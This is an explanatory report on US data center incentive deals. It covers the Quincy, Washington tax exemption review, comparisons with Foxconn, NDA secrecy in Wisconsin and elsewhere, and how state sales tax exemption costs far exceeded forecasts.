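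The best evidence comes from Quincy, Washington, because the state legislature ordered a review and the reviewers published their calculations. Microsoft, Yahoo and others had come to the area by 2007, attracted by cheap power from two hydroelectric dams. They hoped to use an existing sales tax break for manufacturers. When the state attorney general decided that data centers did not qualify, Microsoft and Yahoo stopped construction. In 2010 the legislature created a sales and use tax exemption for data centers in rural counties.

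*2016 Tax Preference Performance Reviews* (2017), from Washington State's legislative audit committee, JLARC, found that the tax base had grown as intended. Data centers had added nearly $1.2 billion to property values in two rural counties since 2011, and the yearly property tax on the data centers had risen by more than $13 million in four years. Quincy has since built a large new high school with the help of that tax base.

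The review was much less certain about whether the state had come out ahead. In fiscal year 2016 the exemption saved companies an estimated $57.4 million in sales tax, while data centers paid $21.9 million in property tax. Whether that was a loss depends on the but-for share, which the reviewers could not find an objective way to measure. They worked out the results for a range of assumptions instead:

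| But-for share | Sales tax lost | Property tax gained | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $57.4 million | $0 | −$57.4 million |
| 50% | $28.7 million | $11.0 million | −$17.7 million |
| 72.4% | $15.9 million | $15.9 million | $0 |
| 100% | $0 | $21.9 million | +$21.9 million |

The exemption paid for itself only if it caused at least 72 percent of the investment. Its costs and benefits were also split unevenly between governments. The state gave up $45.2 million in sales tax and received $4.2 million in property tax, while local governments gave up $12.1 million and received $17.7 million. Quincy could reasonably call the policy a success, even though school districts elsewhere in the state helped pay for it.

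Each company had to create only 35 jobs or three for every 20,000 square feet of server space, whichever was fewer, within six years. The requirements totaled 260 jobs, at a cost of about $205,000 per job every year. By comparison, the $219,000 per job in Wisconsin's original Foxconn contract was the total for 15 years.

The Washington reviewers also used an economic model to estimate how many jobs the state could have supported by spending the money on public services instead. Spending $55 million a year that way would support about 1,057 jobs, so each data center job would have to support three more elsewhere to match it. Based on the model, data processing jobs might barely reach that level, but the reviewers doubted that this broad category represented data centers well.

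The reviewers recommended keeping the exemption because it was meeting the goals in the law. The citizen commission that oversees the reviews agreed, but warned that pressure to create jobs in a weak economy might keep policymakers from considering long-run costs.

### Why some deals went better than others

The timing of public spending explains much of the difference. Wisconsin's state government promised far more than New York did but lost much less on its deal with Foxconn, because it paid credits only after checking the jobs and investment. New York spent early and was left with a half-empty factory and little leverage. Mount Pleasant also spent early, on land and pipes, but Foxconn had signed a guarantee.

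Even a deal that pays only for results can leave the public with costs that the contract doesn't recover. Wisconsin's plan for Foxconn included $408 million to widen an interstate highway and $134 million for other roads. Drivers can use those roads, but the state might have spent the money elsewhere if it had known how few people would commute to the factory.

Renegotiation is harder to judge, because its effect on taxpayers depends on whether the public's contribution shrinks along with the company's. Wisconsin cut its contract with Foxconn from $2.85 billion to $80 million, which saved taxpayers from paying billions for a project that made little sense at a smaller size. In Buffalo, SolarCity moved most of the promised factory jobs elsewhere while the state's spending went up. Residents may not find out how a deal has changed, since renegotiations often happen in private, and Miklian notes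 that governments and companies have fought over whether to disclose them.

Clawbacks are difficult to use when a government needs them, because a company that has missed its job target usually still employs some people and can cut those jobs too. "No one is rooting for this facility to fail," a Buffalo politician told WAMC when Tesla finally met its target. Ohio was in a stronger position because GM had already closed its plant, so the state had little to lose by demanding money. Oregon also had no factory at stake when it recovered $13 million from SolarCity in 2018 because the company had overstated the cost of its projects.

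Withholding money is easier than recovering it. Washington's clawback requires a data center that misses its job target to repay all the sales tax it saved, but the public cannot tell when a company is late. The six-year deadline for creating jobs runs from the date of the company's exemption certificate, which the state's revenue department treats as confidential.

Growth in the tax base mattered more to local budgets than the number of jobs. Quincy had few data center workers but a lot of new taxable property. Maiden also gained valuable buildings and equipment, but it had agreed to refund most of the tax on them. In The Dalles, the local government gained more from the same company once officials asked for a larger share.

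### How often companies meet their job targets

There is no good national figure for how well past deals delivered the jobs they promised. States define jobs differently, many do not publish results, and companies often report their own numbers. The result also depends on which promise is used for comparison. At the end of 2024, Foxconn had 107 percent of the jobs its revised contract required but less than 10 percent of the jobs it had announced in 2017.

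Researchers who compare results with announcements tend to find large shortfalls. The Mackinac Center, a Michigan think tank that opposes business subsidies, followed up on state-backed projects that had made the front page of the Detroit Free Press between 2000 and 2020. It found that companies had created about one in 11 of the jobs announced. Front-page projects are usually the biggest and most ambitious, so the rate for ordinary projects is probably higher.

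The early data centers probably did better, mainly because their targets were low. In Washington, 13 companies had a combined target of 111 well-paid jobs. Judging by their reports for 2014, they had created between 70 and 127, although most still had years left to meet their targets. The range is wide because companies reported wages only in broad bands. The reports also left out contractors, whom the law lets companies count. Auditors therefore could not say whether companies were on track, even though the state had written its job rules into law.

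### Why officials keep offering deals

Economists have long doubted that most incentives change where companies build, but politicians have other reasons to offer them. The political scientists Nathan Jensen and Edmund Malesky ran survey experiments in which American voters read about governors competing for investment. Voters thought better of a governor who had offered incentives, even when the company went elsewhere. An offer lets a politician take credit if the company comes and show some effort if it doesn't. Jensen and Malesky also found that cities with elected mayors offered larger incentives, with weaker oversight, than cities run by appointed managers, which suggests that elections push officials toward generous deals.

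There is also some evidence from real projects. Yang (2024), cited by Miklian, found that attracting a corporate headquarters affects how voters judge the politicians in office. The timing also helps politicians, because a governor can announce thousands of jobs before the next election, while the state pays for the deal over 15 years, often under a later governor.

Development deals do not guarantee politicians a reward from voters. Scott Walker, the governor who brought Foxconn to Wisconsin, narrowly lost reelection in 2018, although one close race with many issues is weak evidence of the effect of one deal. Data centers may help politicians even less. Voters rejected all 42 data center proposals on American ballots in November 2026, according to Miklian. Officials who want credit for bringing in a data center may now have to rely on residents noticing their lower tax bills.

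### How far the comparison with data centers holds

People remember Foxconn and Buffalo because the promises were enormous and the people making them were famous. A town that gets the 35 jobs it expected does not make national news. Residents who bring up these cases at hearings are therefore citing some of the worst outcomes, and they sometimes get details wrong, such as by saying that Wisconsin lost $3 billion on Foxconn. Companies prefer to cite favorable cases like Quincy.

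Data center deals also carry different risks from the Foxconn and SolarCity deals. Foxconn and SolarCity's job promises depended on selling a new product in a difficult market. A data center that promises 50 permanent jobs cannot fall short by 12,000, as Foxconn did. States also rarely construct the building for a data center company, as New York did for SolarCity, so a similar loss is unlikely.

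The main risk is to tax revenue. A data center can create every job in its contract and still pay less tax than a town expected, because its equipment loses value quickly, its owner delays the next building, or the legislature extends its tax break. A minimum taxable value, like the one Mount Pleasant required from both Foxconn and Microsoft, directly addresses the loss of equipment value and the construction delays.

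Mount Pleasant found a second buyer because Microsoft happened to need a large site with prepared land, roads and water pipes. Other towns that prepare sites for data centers in advance may not find one, because if demand for AI computing fell, the companies most likely to want an abandoned site would probably be cutting back as well.

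## Why do residents distrust the promises?

Residents complain more often about how officials and developers are handling the current project, especially when officials have kept it secret, than about Foxconn and similar failures. There is little direct evidence that those failures explain most of the distrust. Nearly all the evidence about residents' reasons is testimony from interviews, hearings and petitions. People may be right about why they distrust a project, but they may also give whichever reason sounds best at a public hearing.

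Distrust is also different from opposition, because a resident can believe every promise about tax revenue and still not want a data center across the road.

### Do people cite earlier deals?

A failed project does not always make a local government wary of the next one. Mount Pleasant, Wisconsin, has approved up to 15 data centers since Foxconn's development there largely fell through. Wisconsin Watch, a nonprofit newsroom, reports that the village wanted another major development because of that failure. The village had empty land and debts to repay, so the failure seems to have made officials keener on the next company, though it may have affected residents differently.

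People in Caledonia, a village in the same county, also lived through the Foxconn affair, but they turned a data center away. The Foxconn affair alone can't explain why the two villages made different choices. Prescott Balch, a retired tech executive who helped defeat the Caledonia proposal, now advises residents in other Wisconsin towns.

The complaints reported from nearby towns are mostly about things other than Foxconn. People at a forum in Kenosha discussed water, electricity, jobs and the environment (Preciado, 2026, *Kenosha residents raise concerns over proposed AI data center development*). In Port Washington, residents asked developers about water, light and noise (Casey, 2026, *At Port Washington Forum, Data Center Developers Face Skeptical Neighbors*). Some of them may have had Foxconn in mind, particularly when they asked about jobs. But Wisconsin Watch's investigation of secret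 data center talks quotes several angry residents, and none of them mentions Foxconn.

Michigan provides a clearer link to past deals. Ground News' *Township leaders sign NDAs to keep data center details from residents* carries a commentary that compares data center secrecy with the state's earlier incentives for electric vehicle and renewable energy companies, whose promised jobs "never materialized." The commentary, from a right-leaning outlet, attacks Governor Gretchen Whitmer's administration. It shows that critics use the argument, but not that it changed any resident's mind.

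Some people distrust data centers because Wisconsin's electricity customers still owe nearly $1 billion for coal plants that have closed or will close soon. The Clean Economy Coalition of Wisconsin wants the state to pause data center approvals until it has a plan to avoid more such costs.

The timing is also evidence against old deals being the main cause of the change in public opinion. Virginians turned against local data centers between 2023 and 2026, well after Foxconn had scaled back its Wisconsin plans. Old failures could still matter if people think about them only once a developer arrives in their own town.

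### What Gallatin learned from Meta

In 2020, Facebook, now Meta, chose Gallatin, Tennessee, a city of 43,000 near Nashville, for a data center that it went on to build. Before the announcement, officials used the code name "Project Woolhawk," and the city's economic development director would not confirm the company's identity, according to Data Center Knowledge.

City leaders approved tax breaks worth an estimated $19.5 million that May, also before the announcement. They had a study estimating a local tax benefit of $62.7 million, according to Tennessee Central's *Sumner County Announces Facebook’s 982,000SF Facility*. *Why Facebook is Pouring $800M Into This Farmland*, from Gallatin Gets It, predicted that the data center would become the county's largest taxpayer even with the tax breaks.

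Mayor Paige Brown says Meta is now the largest revenue contributor to the city and county, according to WPLN, Nashville's public radio station. Meta paid local government an estimated $1.8 million in 2025. At that rate it would need about 35 years to pay $62.7 million, although the study may have counted other taxes, such as those from construction and workers' spending.

The number of jobs is less clear. Meta once said the data center supported over 100 operational jobs, according to the Tennessee Municipal League, and Brown gave WPLN a similar estimate. Meta's spokesperson then put the number at about 65. The difference may come from definitions, such as whether contractors are counted. City Councilman Pascal Jouvence said nobody had ever told him the exact number.

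Jouvence also didn't know until recently where Meta's payments had gone. Under its contract, the city's Industrial Development Board was supposed to give half to the city and half to the county. Records showed that much of the money had gone to county schools, which Brown said was within the board's discretion. Meanwhile, the city had dropped a fire truck from its budget because it could not afford one. Schools may be a good use of the money, but not knowing where one data center's payments had gone gave Jouvence, a councilman, little reason to believe promises about a second.

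One neighbor, Elizabeth Holmes, said a construction blast shook her house. Engineers sent by the city blamed a crack in it on settling, but the company paid her $2,500, and she had to sign a promise not to sue.

Brown still defends the project, though she told WPLN that with hindsight she "probably wouldn't agree to a PILOT." In July 2026 the city council paused new data center applications for 60 days, and in August the planning commission recommended a 12-month moratorium. Meta built what it promised, so doubts in Gallatin come more from missing information and terms that now look too generous than from a failed project. However, this evidence comes from a handful of interviews in one city.

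### How companies keep a project secret

A company can stay anonymous in several ways. A non-disclosure agreement, or NDA, stops officials from revealing its identity or plans, and sometimes from admitting that talks are taking place. A code name lets officials discuss the project in emails and public documents without naming the company. A shell company, a separate legal entity with little or no business of its own, can buy land and sign contracts to keep the parent company's name out of public records.

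Meta used a shell company and a nondisclosure agreement in Beaver Dam, Wisconsin, a city of 16,000 where it is now building a $1 billion data center. On December 1, 2023, the city's economic development corporation signed the agreement with the shell company, Balloonist LLC. The agreement mentioned only a "project" and barred the corporation from revealing that the project existed.

The city council then voted 12 to 0 in July 2024 to approve a preliminary agreement with a second shell company, Degas LLC. In November it created a tax increment district to help fund the development. The agendas and minutes for the two meetings did not mention a data center, so a resident who read them would not have known what the council was voting for.

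The development corporation announced a "potential data center project" in February 2025, 14 months after it signed the NDA, without naming the company. A news report identified Meta as the likely owner in April, and Meta confirmed it in December in a Facebook post, writing that it was honored to have joined the community. A resident wrote the first reply, "We would have been honored to have the opportunity to decline this."

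Trent Campbell, who leads the development corporation, told Wisconsin Watch that the city had been as transparent as it could be, and that for months after the NDA nobody knew whether the project would happen. That uncertainty is a fair reason to stay quiet about an early inquiry, but a weaker one after the council has voted to prepare for the project.

Balloonist also signed an NDA with Menomonie, in northwest Wisconsin, in February 2024. Two months later the city council changed its zoning ordinance so that "warehousing" included data centers. The public did not learn of the $1.6 billion proposal until July 2025. The mayor put it on hold that September, and in January 2026 the council reversed the zoning change.

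### How common NDAs are, and why officials sign them

There is no reliable national count of nondisclosure agreements (NDAs). Critics most often cite a figure of 25 out of 31 from Virginia. Wisconsin Watch describes these as projects with NDAs, while the AI Now Institute, a research group that wants to slow data center construction, describes them as localities with NDAs. *Tech companies and local officials are covering data center talks in NDAs* (Michigan Public, 2026) says reporters in Louisiana found at least 54 NDAs signed by elected officials, though these cover several kinds of business projects. These investigations show that NDAs are routine in some places, but reporters tend to look where they already suspect secrecy.

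NDAs can require elected officials to refuse to answer their own voters. Type Investigations' *A muzzle on elected officials* (2026) describes a woman in northwest Louisiana who asked her mayor and several state legislators about a nearby project. All had signed NDAs, and none gave her an answer. In February 2026 the governor announced that it was a $12 billion Amazon data center. In one New Mexico county, staff negotiated over a $165 billion project under an NDA that kept information about it even from elected officials.

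Companies defend NDAs mainly on commercial grounds. Tricia Braun, who directs the Wisconsin Data Center Coalition, told Wisconsin Watch that a company does not want competitors to know where it is investing or how fast. Secrecy can also keep land prices down, since a farmer who learns that the buyer is Meta will probably ask for more. In Person County, North Carolina, NDAs hid a $27 million land sale for months while officials prepared for a Microsoft data center, according to Wake Forest University's *The Data Center That Didn’t Exist*.

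Secrecy in these negotiations benefits companies more than local governments. A developer negotiating with several counties knows what each has offered, but the counties can't share that information with each other. David Cuillier, who studies public records at the University of Florida, told Michigan Public that companies control information to keep that advantage.

Braun says the public should find out about a proposal when it is ready for elected officials to consider, after staff have checked the zoning, water and power. Balch wants residents to know well before then. Beaver Dam's announcement came too late even by Braun's standard, because the council had first voted on the project seven months earlier.

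### Secrecy without an NDA

Husch Blackwell's *The data center reckoning is coming to your state*, a law firm's analysis, says that "the trigger was transparency" in Wisconsin, where residents turned on the projects after learning about the NDAs. That fits Menomonie fairly well. But the outcomes of Wisconsin's seven largest projects don't line up neatly with whether officials had signed one:

| Community | NDA | What happened |
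|---|---|---|
| Beaver Dam | Yes | Meta is building the data center |
| Menomonie | Yes | The mayor put the project on hold |
| Kenosha | Yes | Microsoft bought 240 acres, which the city annexed |
| Janesville | Yes, two months after a public announcement | The city was negotiating with a developer in January 2026 |
| Port Washington | No | Construction began, and a recall of the mayor failed |
| Mount Pleasant | No | Microsoft finished its first building and plans more |
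| DeForest | No | The village rejected the project |

DeForest, a suburb of Madison, had no nondisclosure agreement, but its staff were discussing strategy with the developer QTS seven months before the public announcement in October 2025. That November the village president, Jane Cahill Wolfgram, told residents that board members had "just learned about this project in the last couple of weeks," but QTS had offered them private meetings about ten weeks earlier. The village later turned down the $12 billion project despite QTS's offer of unusually broad community investments and protections, according to *Why Madison Suburb of DeForest Shot Down $12 Billion Data Center Project* (Kertscher, 2026).

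Port Washington Mayor Ted Neitzke said a data center could cut property taxes in half, according to Wisconsin Public Radio. He also boasted that the city had not signed a nondisclosure agreement. On the same day, the city was in court for releasing emails about the project without their attachments, according to PBS Wisconsin.

Wisconsin Watch found some secrecy in all seven places, so there is no fully open project to compare them with. The cases therefore cannot show how much opposition is due to secrecy.

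Secrecy also makes the promises harder to check. Researchers at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee argued that without figures for water and electricity use, the public cannot tell whether hosting a data center is in its interest. Residents can reasonably doubt a developer who withholds this information, even if they know nothing about Foxconn.

### What states have done about it

Most state efforts to restrict NDAs so far have been bills that have not become law. In January 2026 Clint Moses, a Republican state representative from Menomonie, proposed banning NDAs for data centers in Wisconsin. The sponsors said their bill would still protect trade secrets, according to Wisconsin Public Radio (2026). Lawmakers in Florida, Michigan and New Jersey were considering similar bans. A narrower Georgia bill would prohibit NDAs that hide a data center's use of water or electricity. The AI Now Institute's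 guide also lists bills in New York, Indiana and Illinois that cover economic development generally. According to the guide, none of the bills it lists had passed when it was written.

A ban on NDAs would not stop developers from using shell companies, so the AI Now Institute recommends that states require developers to name every company involved, including the eventual user. It also recommends that states stop companies from treating water and energy use as trade secrets.

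Microsoft has announced that it will no longer sign nondisclosure agreements with local governments, according to Wisconsin Public Radio. That weakens the claim that data center companies need these agreements, but the change matters less if a company can still buy land through intermediaries.

### Stokes County and the missing notice

In Stokes County, North Carolina, residents knew the developer's name, but the county commissioners still approved its rezoning request after the planning board recommended denial. Engineered Land Solutions, a Charlotte company, announced Project Delta in November 2025 and asked the county to rezone more than 1,800 acres near Walnut Cove, according to Blackridge Research's *Walnut Cove Data Center Project*. The commissioners approved the request by three votes to two on January 12, 2026.

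Residents and nonprofits sued in March over a data center rezoning in Stokes County, North Carolina. In April the commissioners voided the rezoning and acknowledged that the county had not given the public notice that state law requires, according to Development Docket's *Stokes County, NC Voids Data Center Rezoning After Lawsuit Exposes Flawed Process* (2026).

The Stokes County planning board voted 6–1 in July for a six-month pause on data center development, according to WHQR's *Stokes planning board backs pause on data center development* (2026). Days later, at an overflowing meeting, the county commissioners rejected the pause. They also voted to allow data centers in heavy manufacturing districts across the county, according to *What is going on with data centers in Stokes County, North Carolina?* (2026) by the Southern Coalition for Social Justice, whose lawyers represent the opponents.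 The developer applied again the following week.

The developer says Project Delta will create 250 to 500 jobs and bring in up to $40 million a year, according to Skibell (2026), in *The data center boom — and its tax promises — run into rural resistance*. Clean Water for NC's campaign handout opposing the project, *Project Delta Data Center* (2025), pointed out that the developer was not a tech company and had no customer for the site. If nobody moves in, the county will not see most of that money. The petition *Protect Stokes County! Reject Project Delta!* says more generally that the numbers are only projections.

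People around Walnut Cove have fought off timber mills, gas drillers and coal ash dumps. That experience may have made them quicker to organise, but those fights were over pollution and unwanted land use, not a subsidised employer's broken promises.

Public notice is also in dispute in Iowa, where Woodbury County has gone to court to challenge the city of Salix's annexation of land for a data center. The county says, among other things, that the city failed to notify residents properly. A speaker for the project asked people there for "the opportunity to earn your trust" (Brummer, 2026). In September 2026, Waterloo paused new data center projects for 90 days, joining a growing list of Iowa communities that have paused them, according to *Iowa City Hits Pause on Data Centers* (Krishnan, 2026).

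### What surveys say about trust

Pollsters mostly ask people whether they want a data center nearby or what harm they expect from one, and rarely whether they trust the developer or the officials in charge. In Gallup's long-running polls, roughly two-thirds of Americans say they trust their local government to handle local problems, so people do not seem to start out deeply suspicious of it.

Research on related topics gives some support to the idea that secrecy causes distrust. Koyama and colleagues review studies of data-sharing projects, which suggest that backlash is more likely when people feel poorly informed or learn too late that a company is involved. They also cite interview studies in which residents near data centers said they were surprised by how fast their area had changed. The interviews show how residents felt, but they can't separate the effect of secrecy from the effect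 of the data centers themselves.

A survey experiment could better test why residents distrust developers' promises. Researchers could describe the same data center to everyone, tell one random group about a failed past deal and another about a nondisclosure agreement, and compare how much each group believed the developer.

### Other reasons to oppose a data center

Rising electricity bills could make residents doubt developers' assurances regardless of past deals, and some utilities have given them reason to. In August 2026 the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), the federal utility that supplies Meta in Gallatin, created a separate rate that will raise data centers' bills by about 10 percent on average. Its chief financial officer said this would "align them with their costs," which implies that data centers had been paying too little.

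Attachment to the land is another explanation, and it may be the strongest one in Stokes County. The Project Delta site once held villages of the Saura people and, later, slave plantations. The project's opponents include Native American groups and descendants of both the enslaved people and the plantation owners. At the January hearing, one resident, Elijah Evans, asked the commissioners how much money it would take to "sell the soul of this county." Better evidence about tax revenue would not address his objection. Commissioner Sonya Cox did not much want a data center either, but she voted for it because the county needed the money.

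Some people also object to the companies themselves. Sami Scheetz, a county supervisor in Linn County, Iowa, writes in *Linn County's data center ordinance is pro-community* (Scheetz, 2026) that residents keep asking "What's in it for us?" when trillion-dollar corporations stand to profit. This complaint is about fairness, and a resident could make it while believing all of the developer's figures. *In Wisconsin Rapids, data center objections include developers' Russian connections* (Kertscher, 2026) reports that residents question the backgrounds of two men involved in a project there, including their Russian connections.

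Miklian cites several studies which found that homeowners have disproportionate influence over land-use decisions because they have time to attend public hearings and property at stake. In one of them, Katherine Levine Einstein and colleagues found that people who spoke at planning and zoning meetings in Massachusetts were more likely than other voters to own their homes, and that most opposed new housing. People who speak at meetings about data centers also tend to be less supportive of the projects than local officials are.

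Financial interest can matter as much as trust. Miklian also cites a study of fracking, a method of drilling for gas, in New York. It found that campaigns for a local ban succeeded more often where residents feared drilling close to home and only a few property owners expected income from leases. Where only a few landowners profit from a data center, most neighbors would have reason to fight it even if they trusted the developer.

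## What do state tax breaks cost, and why did the cost outrun the forecasts?

State legislators, rather than the residents who speak at zoning hearings, vote on the costliest state subsidy for data centers, the sales and use tax exemption. Many legislators relied on forecasts that were far too low. When Texas created its exemption in 2013 and expanded it in 2015, fiscal analysts projected "no significant fiscal impact," according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026). Texas now expects to forgo more than $3 billion in tax revenue over two years.

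### How an exemption grows

Because the cost of a sales tax exemption depends on how much companies buy, their budgets determine the state's bill.

In *Cloudy With a Loss of Spending Control*, LeRoy and Tarczynska (2025) of Good Jobs First, a watchdog group that wants states to cancel the exemptions, blame the way states wrote their laws. They point out that most legislatures set the requirements for the exemptions when data centers were much smaller. In Texas, for example, a company needs a building of 100,000 square feet, $200 million of investment over five years and 20 jobs that pay at least 120 percent of the area's median salary (The Texas Tribune, 2026). A large AI campus can spend many times that amount on servers alone, so almost every new project qualifies. Tennessee has even lowered its requirements, from $250 million and 25 jobs to $100 million and 15 jobs.

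As of April 2025, no state capped how much one company could save or how much the state could lose in a year. The exemptions run for up to 20 years in Texas and up to 40 for some companies in Ohio, and six states set no end date.

The lack of caps probably matters more than automatic qualification, because the cost also soared in Ohio, where a state board must approve each project.

Most of these laws also exempt replacement servers. Suppose a campus opens with $5 billion of exempt equipment in a state with a 6 percent sales tax. The owner saves $300 million. If the owner replaces everything at the same price in years 5, 10 and 15, it saves another $300 million each time. Over 20 years the exemption costs the state $1.2 billion, four times the cost of exempting the first purchase alone.

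If one such campus opens every year, the state's yearly cost rises like this:

| Years | Tax forgone on new campuses | Tax forgone on replacements | Total per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | $300 million | $0 | $300 million |
| 6–10 | $300 million | $300 million | $600 million |
| 11–15 | $300 million | $600 million | $900 million |
| 16–20 | $300 million | $900 million | $1.2 billion |

The pace of construction stays the same in this example, but the yearly cost quadruples. An analyst who looked only at the first five years would see no growth. More companies now keep equipment for longer than five years, according to the Virginia Department of Taxation's *Biennial Data Center Retail Sales and Use Tax Exemption Report* (2026). That would slow the growth in cost, while more expensive AI chips would speed it up.

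Projections from Washington State give a rough idea of how much replacement equipment matters in an older market. The governor's office projected that taxing this equipment would raise $60 million a year, according to *Data Centers To Lose Out on Tax Breaks in $25 Million Boost* (Robinson, 2026). It expects just over $25 million a year from taxing the equipment in new data centers.

In states where the boom is recent, most of the cost so far has probably come from new construction. Most servers bought in 2025 will need replacing around 2030, so much of the cost of tax breaks on replacements is still to come.

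Some states also exempt electricity. In Texas, a data center saves tax on every power bill as well as every server. Minnesota repealed its electricity exemption in 2025, and its estimate of the yearly revenue loss fell (Minnesota Legislative Budget Office, 2026).

### Forecasts and outcomes

News reports often mix figures for state tax alone with figures that include local tax. The table keeps them apart.

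| State | Taxes counted | Forecast | Later figure | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virginia | State, regional and local | $56.6 million for fiscal 2021 | $1.94 billion for fiscal 2025 | 34 times |
| Ohio | State only | $135.8 million for 2025 | $1.57 billion for 2025 | Almost 12 times |
| Texas | State only | $130 million for fiscal 2025 | $1 billion for fiscal 2025 (a new forecast) | Almost 8 times |
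| Georgia | State and local | $296 million for fiscal 2025 | Over $1 billion for fiscal 2025 | More than 3 times |

Virginia's legislature first expected to lose about $2.1 million a year, according to The Commonwealth Institute's *Virginia's Data Center Tax Debate* (2026). The $56.6 million forecast came with a 2016 renewal of the exemption. The institute, which favors ending the exemption, says the cost has grown to 900 times the original estimate. That multiple is correct for the $2.1 million estimate but far too high for the 2016 forecast. The 34-fold increase is also a little unfair to the forecasters, because it compares their figure for 2021 with the cost four years later. In fiscal year 2022, the exemption cost $411 million, about seven times the forecast for the year before.

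Virginia's $1.94 billion is the total that data center operators reported, and no state agency checked it. The state's own share is smaller. Virginia's JLARC counted $2.73 billion for fiscal years 2021 to 2024. A year later it put the annual average for 2021 to 2025 at $811.5 million, according to Potomac Local News' *Virginia data center tax break returns 22 cents per $1* (2026). These figures imply a cost of about $1.3 billion in fiscal 2025, probably for the state share alone.

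State finance staff expect the exemption to cost $1.3 billion in fiscal 2027 and up to $1.79 billion by 2032 (Andrews, 2026, *Virginia budget with data center tax moves to Spanberger’s desk*). If those estimates also cover only the state share, they imply almost no growth between 2025 and 2027. The combined state and local cost had just risen by 50 percent in one year, so Virginia may well be underestimating again.

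Ohio's tax department greatly underestimated the state's loss for 2024, even though the year was nearly over. In November 2024 it put the loss at $130 million for fiscal 2024, but it later reported an actual loss of $554.9 million for 2024, according to News 5 Cleveland. The two figures may cover slightly different twelve-month periods, but that could not explain a gap this large. In 2025, companies saved $446 million in local sales tax, Signal Ohio (2026) reported, which brings the combined state and local total to about $2 billion, up from $722 million in 2024.

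Texas made its $130 million forecast in February 2023 and raised it to $1 billion in January 2025. It then forecast a loss of $3.2 billion over two years. Brad Reynolds, the state's chief revenue estimator, told senators in July 2026 that the next estimate would be "significantly higher." The state had approved 59 more data centers for the exemption in 2026 and expected to add about ten a month.

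In Georgia, the state exemption waives local sales tax too, so counties lose revenue without voting on it. The governor's budget office found that the cost passed $1 billion in fiscal 2025, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *DATA SURGE* (2026). Good Jobs First's 2026 update, summarised by AutoInformed, puts Georgia's projected cost for fiscal 2026 at $2.5 billion, including $1.1 billion in losses to local governments. A county board that accepts a data center may find that the state has already given away part of the benefit.

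Louisiana was not among the ten costliest states in LeRoy and Tarczynska's 2025 list. Its revenue department now projects that the state will lose $1.68 billion in state sales tax in fiscal 2026, according to Mckendry, a reporter for The Center Square.

Nobody in 2013 could reasonably have predicted the AI boom, but the cost is also hard to forecast because a few companies make most of the purchases. In Virginia, five companies received 82 percent of the benefit in 2023, so one company's decision to build a campus can make a statewide forecast wrong. Analysts who project from past growth will miss that decision, especially if the company is keeping it secret.

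### What states do not know

Many states do not publish the actual cost, so it cannot be compared with the forecast. Good Jobs First found that 14 of the 37 states with these exemptions did not publish timely totals, according to The Utah Investigative Journalism Project's *Mystery price tag* (2026).

Utah does not collect data on tax-exempt purchases because a 2009 law ended the requirement for businesses to report them. The reports had been too patchy to be reliable, and legislators were thinking mainly about factories when they passed the law. The state tax commission is supposed to publish estimates instead, but it says it cannot do so when only a few companies use an exemption.

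Tennessee has 25 data center exemptions, and its revenue department will not name the companies. A department spokesperson said that companies do not report the information to it, according to States Newsroom's *Nashville lawmaker proposes pause on data center tax exemptions* (2026). But LeRoy and Tarczynska found an estimate of $103.6 million for 2025 in the state's budget documents, including $27 million in local tax. The state apparently has no company reports to check that estimate against.

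States commonly cite taxpayer confidentiality as a reason for withholding totals, because when only a few companies benefit, a competitor might work out what each one spent. Ohio will not release totals from before 2024 because fewer than ten companies were using the exemption. Withholding totals protects companies while few of them use an exemption, which is when a legislature could most easily change course. *Big tech is investing millions in data centers* (Hong, 2026) reports that Illinois's published totals rose from $10 million in 2020 to about $370 million in 2023, after which the state stopped publishing them.

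Indiana's legislative analysts said in 2024 that they could not give a cost for the exemption because too few companies had claimed it. A state-commissioned report has now put the loss since 2019 at $825 million or more, according to Focal News' *Indiana Data Centers Skirt $825 Million in State Taxes, Report Finds* (2026).

Texas has better information about the cost than about whether companies are keeping their promises. It lets data centers certify their own compliance, Red River Radio (2026) reported. By July 2026 the state had audited, or begun auditing, only 20 of its 138 qualifying data centers. Six failed or withdrew. At least four of them had not created enough jobs, one had not built enough floor space, and one reported that its required power agreement had fallen through.

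Companies that fail to meet the tax break's requirements must repay the tax they saved. One had to repay nearly $5.6 million after giving up its certificate, according to Texas Standard's *Texas lawmakers question whether multibillion-dollar data center tax break still benefits the state*.

The 30 percent failure rate can't be applied to all Texas data centers, because the state did not choose the 20 at random and most of the others are still within the five years that the law gives them to meet their targets. The five-year wait is itself a problem because companies start saving tax immediately. At about ten new certificates a month, Texas could approve another 600 data centers before the first of them reached its deadline.

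Ohio also keeps poor records of the tax breaks it has promised. A state spreadsheet that officials had mostly kept from the public lists at least $2.3 billion in exemptions promised to 18 companies, according to Signal Ohio. Some of those promises run for 40 years. Yet companies saved $2.1 billion in state sales tax in 2024 and 2025 alone, so the total promised must be far larger than the spreadsheet shows.

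### Is forgone revenue really a loss?

The industry's main reply is that a state cannot lose tax on a data center that would have gone elsewhere, so the real loss depends on how much of the investment came only because of the exemption. Virginia's exemption reduced state and local taxes by $3.23 billion over fiscal years 2024 and 2025. If 90 percent of the investment came because of the exemption, as Virginia's report assumes, the state and its localities lost about $323 million, the tax on the other 10 percent. Consultants for Ohio's chamber of commerce estimated that repeal would reduce data center investment there by about 35 percent over five years. That implies about 65 percent would come without the exemption, so a much larger share of the exempted tax would be a real loss.

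Tax breaks for replacement servers are harder for the industry to justify, because a company that already has a building, a power connection and trained staff has more reason to stay in a state than a company still choosing a site has to build there. Virginia's report, however, treats existing jobs as at risk because a data center could become obsolete and close without subsidised replacements. That could happen to an old building, but it seems unlikely for a new AI campus with a scarce grid connection.

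The industry's reply also applies better to a single state than to the whole country. If a data center goes to Ohio instead of Virginia, Virginia loses some revenue, but the country still gets the data center. If nearly every state offers the exemption, companies save the tax wherever they build, and each state has to keep giving up revenue just to avoid losing data centers to the others.

The National Taxpayers Union, which campaigns for lower taxes, argues instead that servers are production equipment, like metalworking machines, and that states should not charge sales tax on production equipment. By its count, 46 states either exempt manufacturing machinery automatically or have no general sales tax. Ohio's exemption for manufacturers costs about $2.5 billion a year, more than its exemption for data centers.

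This is a good reason to treat servers and factory machines alike. But it would apply even if the exemption attracted no data centers, so legislators who accept it should stop describing the exemption as a way to win projects. It also doesn't address how to replace the lost revenue. Texas state senator Phil King, a Republican, argued at the July hearing that other residents would have to make up the difference.

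### Attempts to end the exemptions

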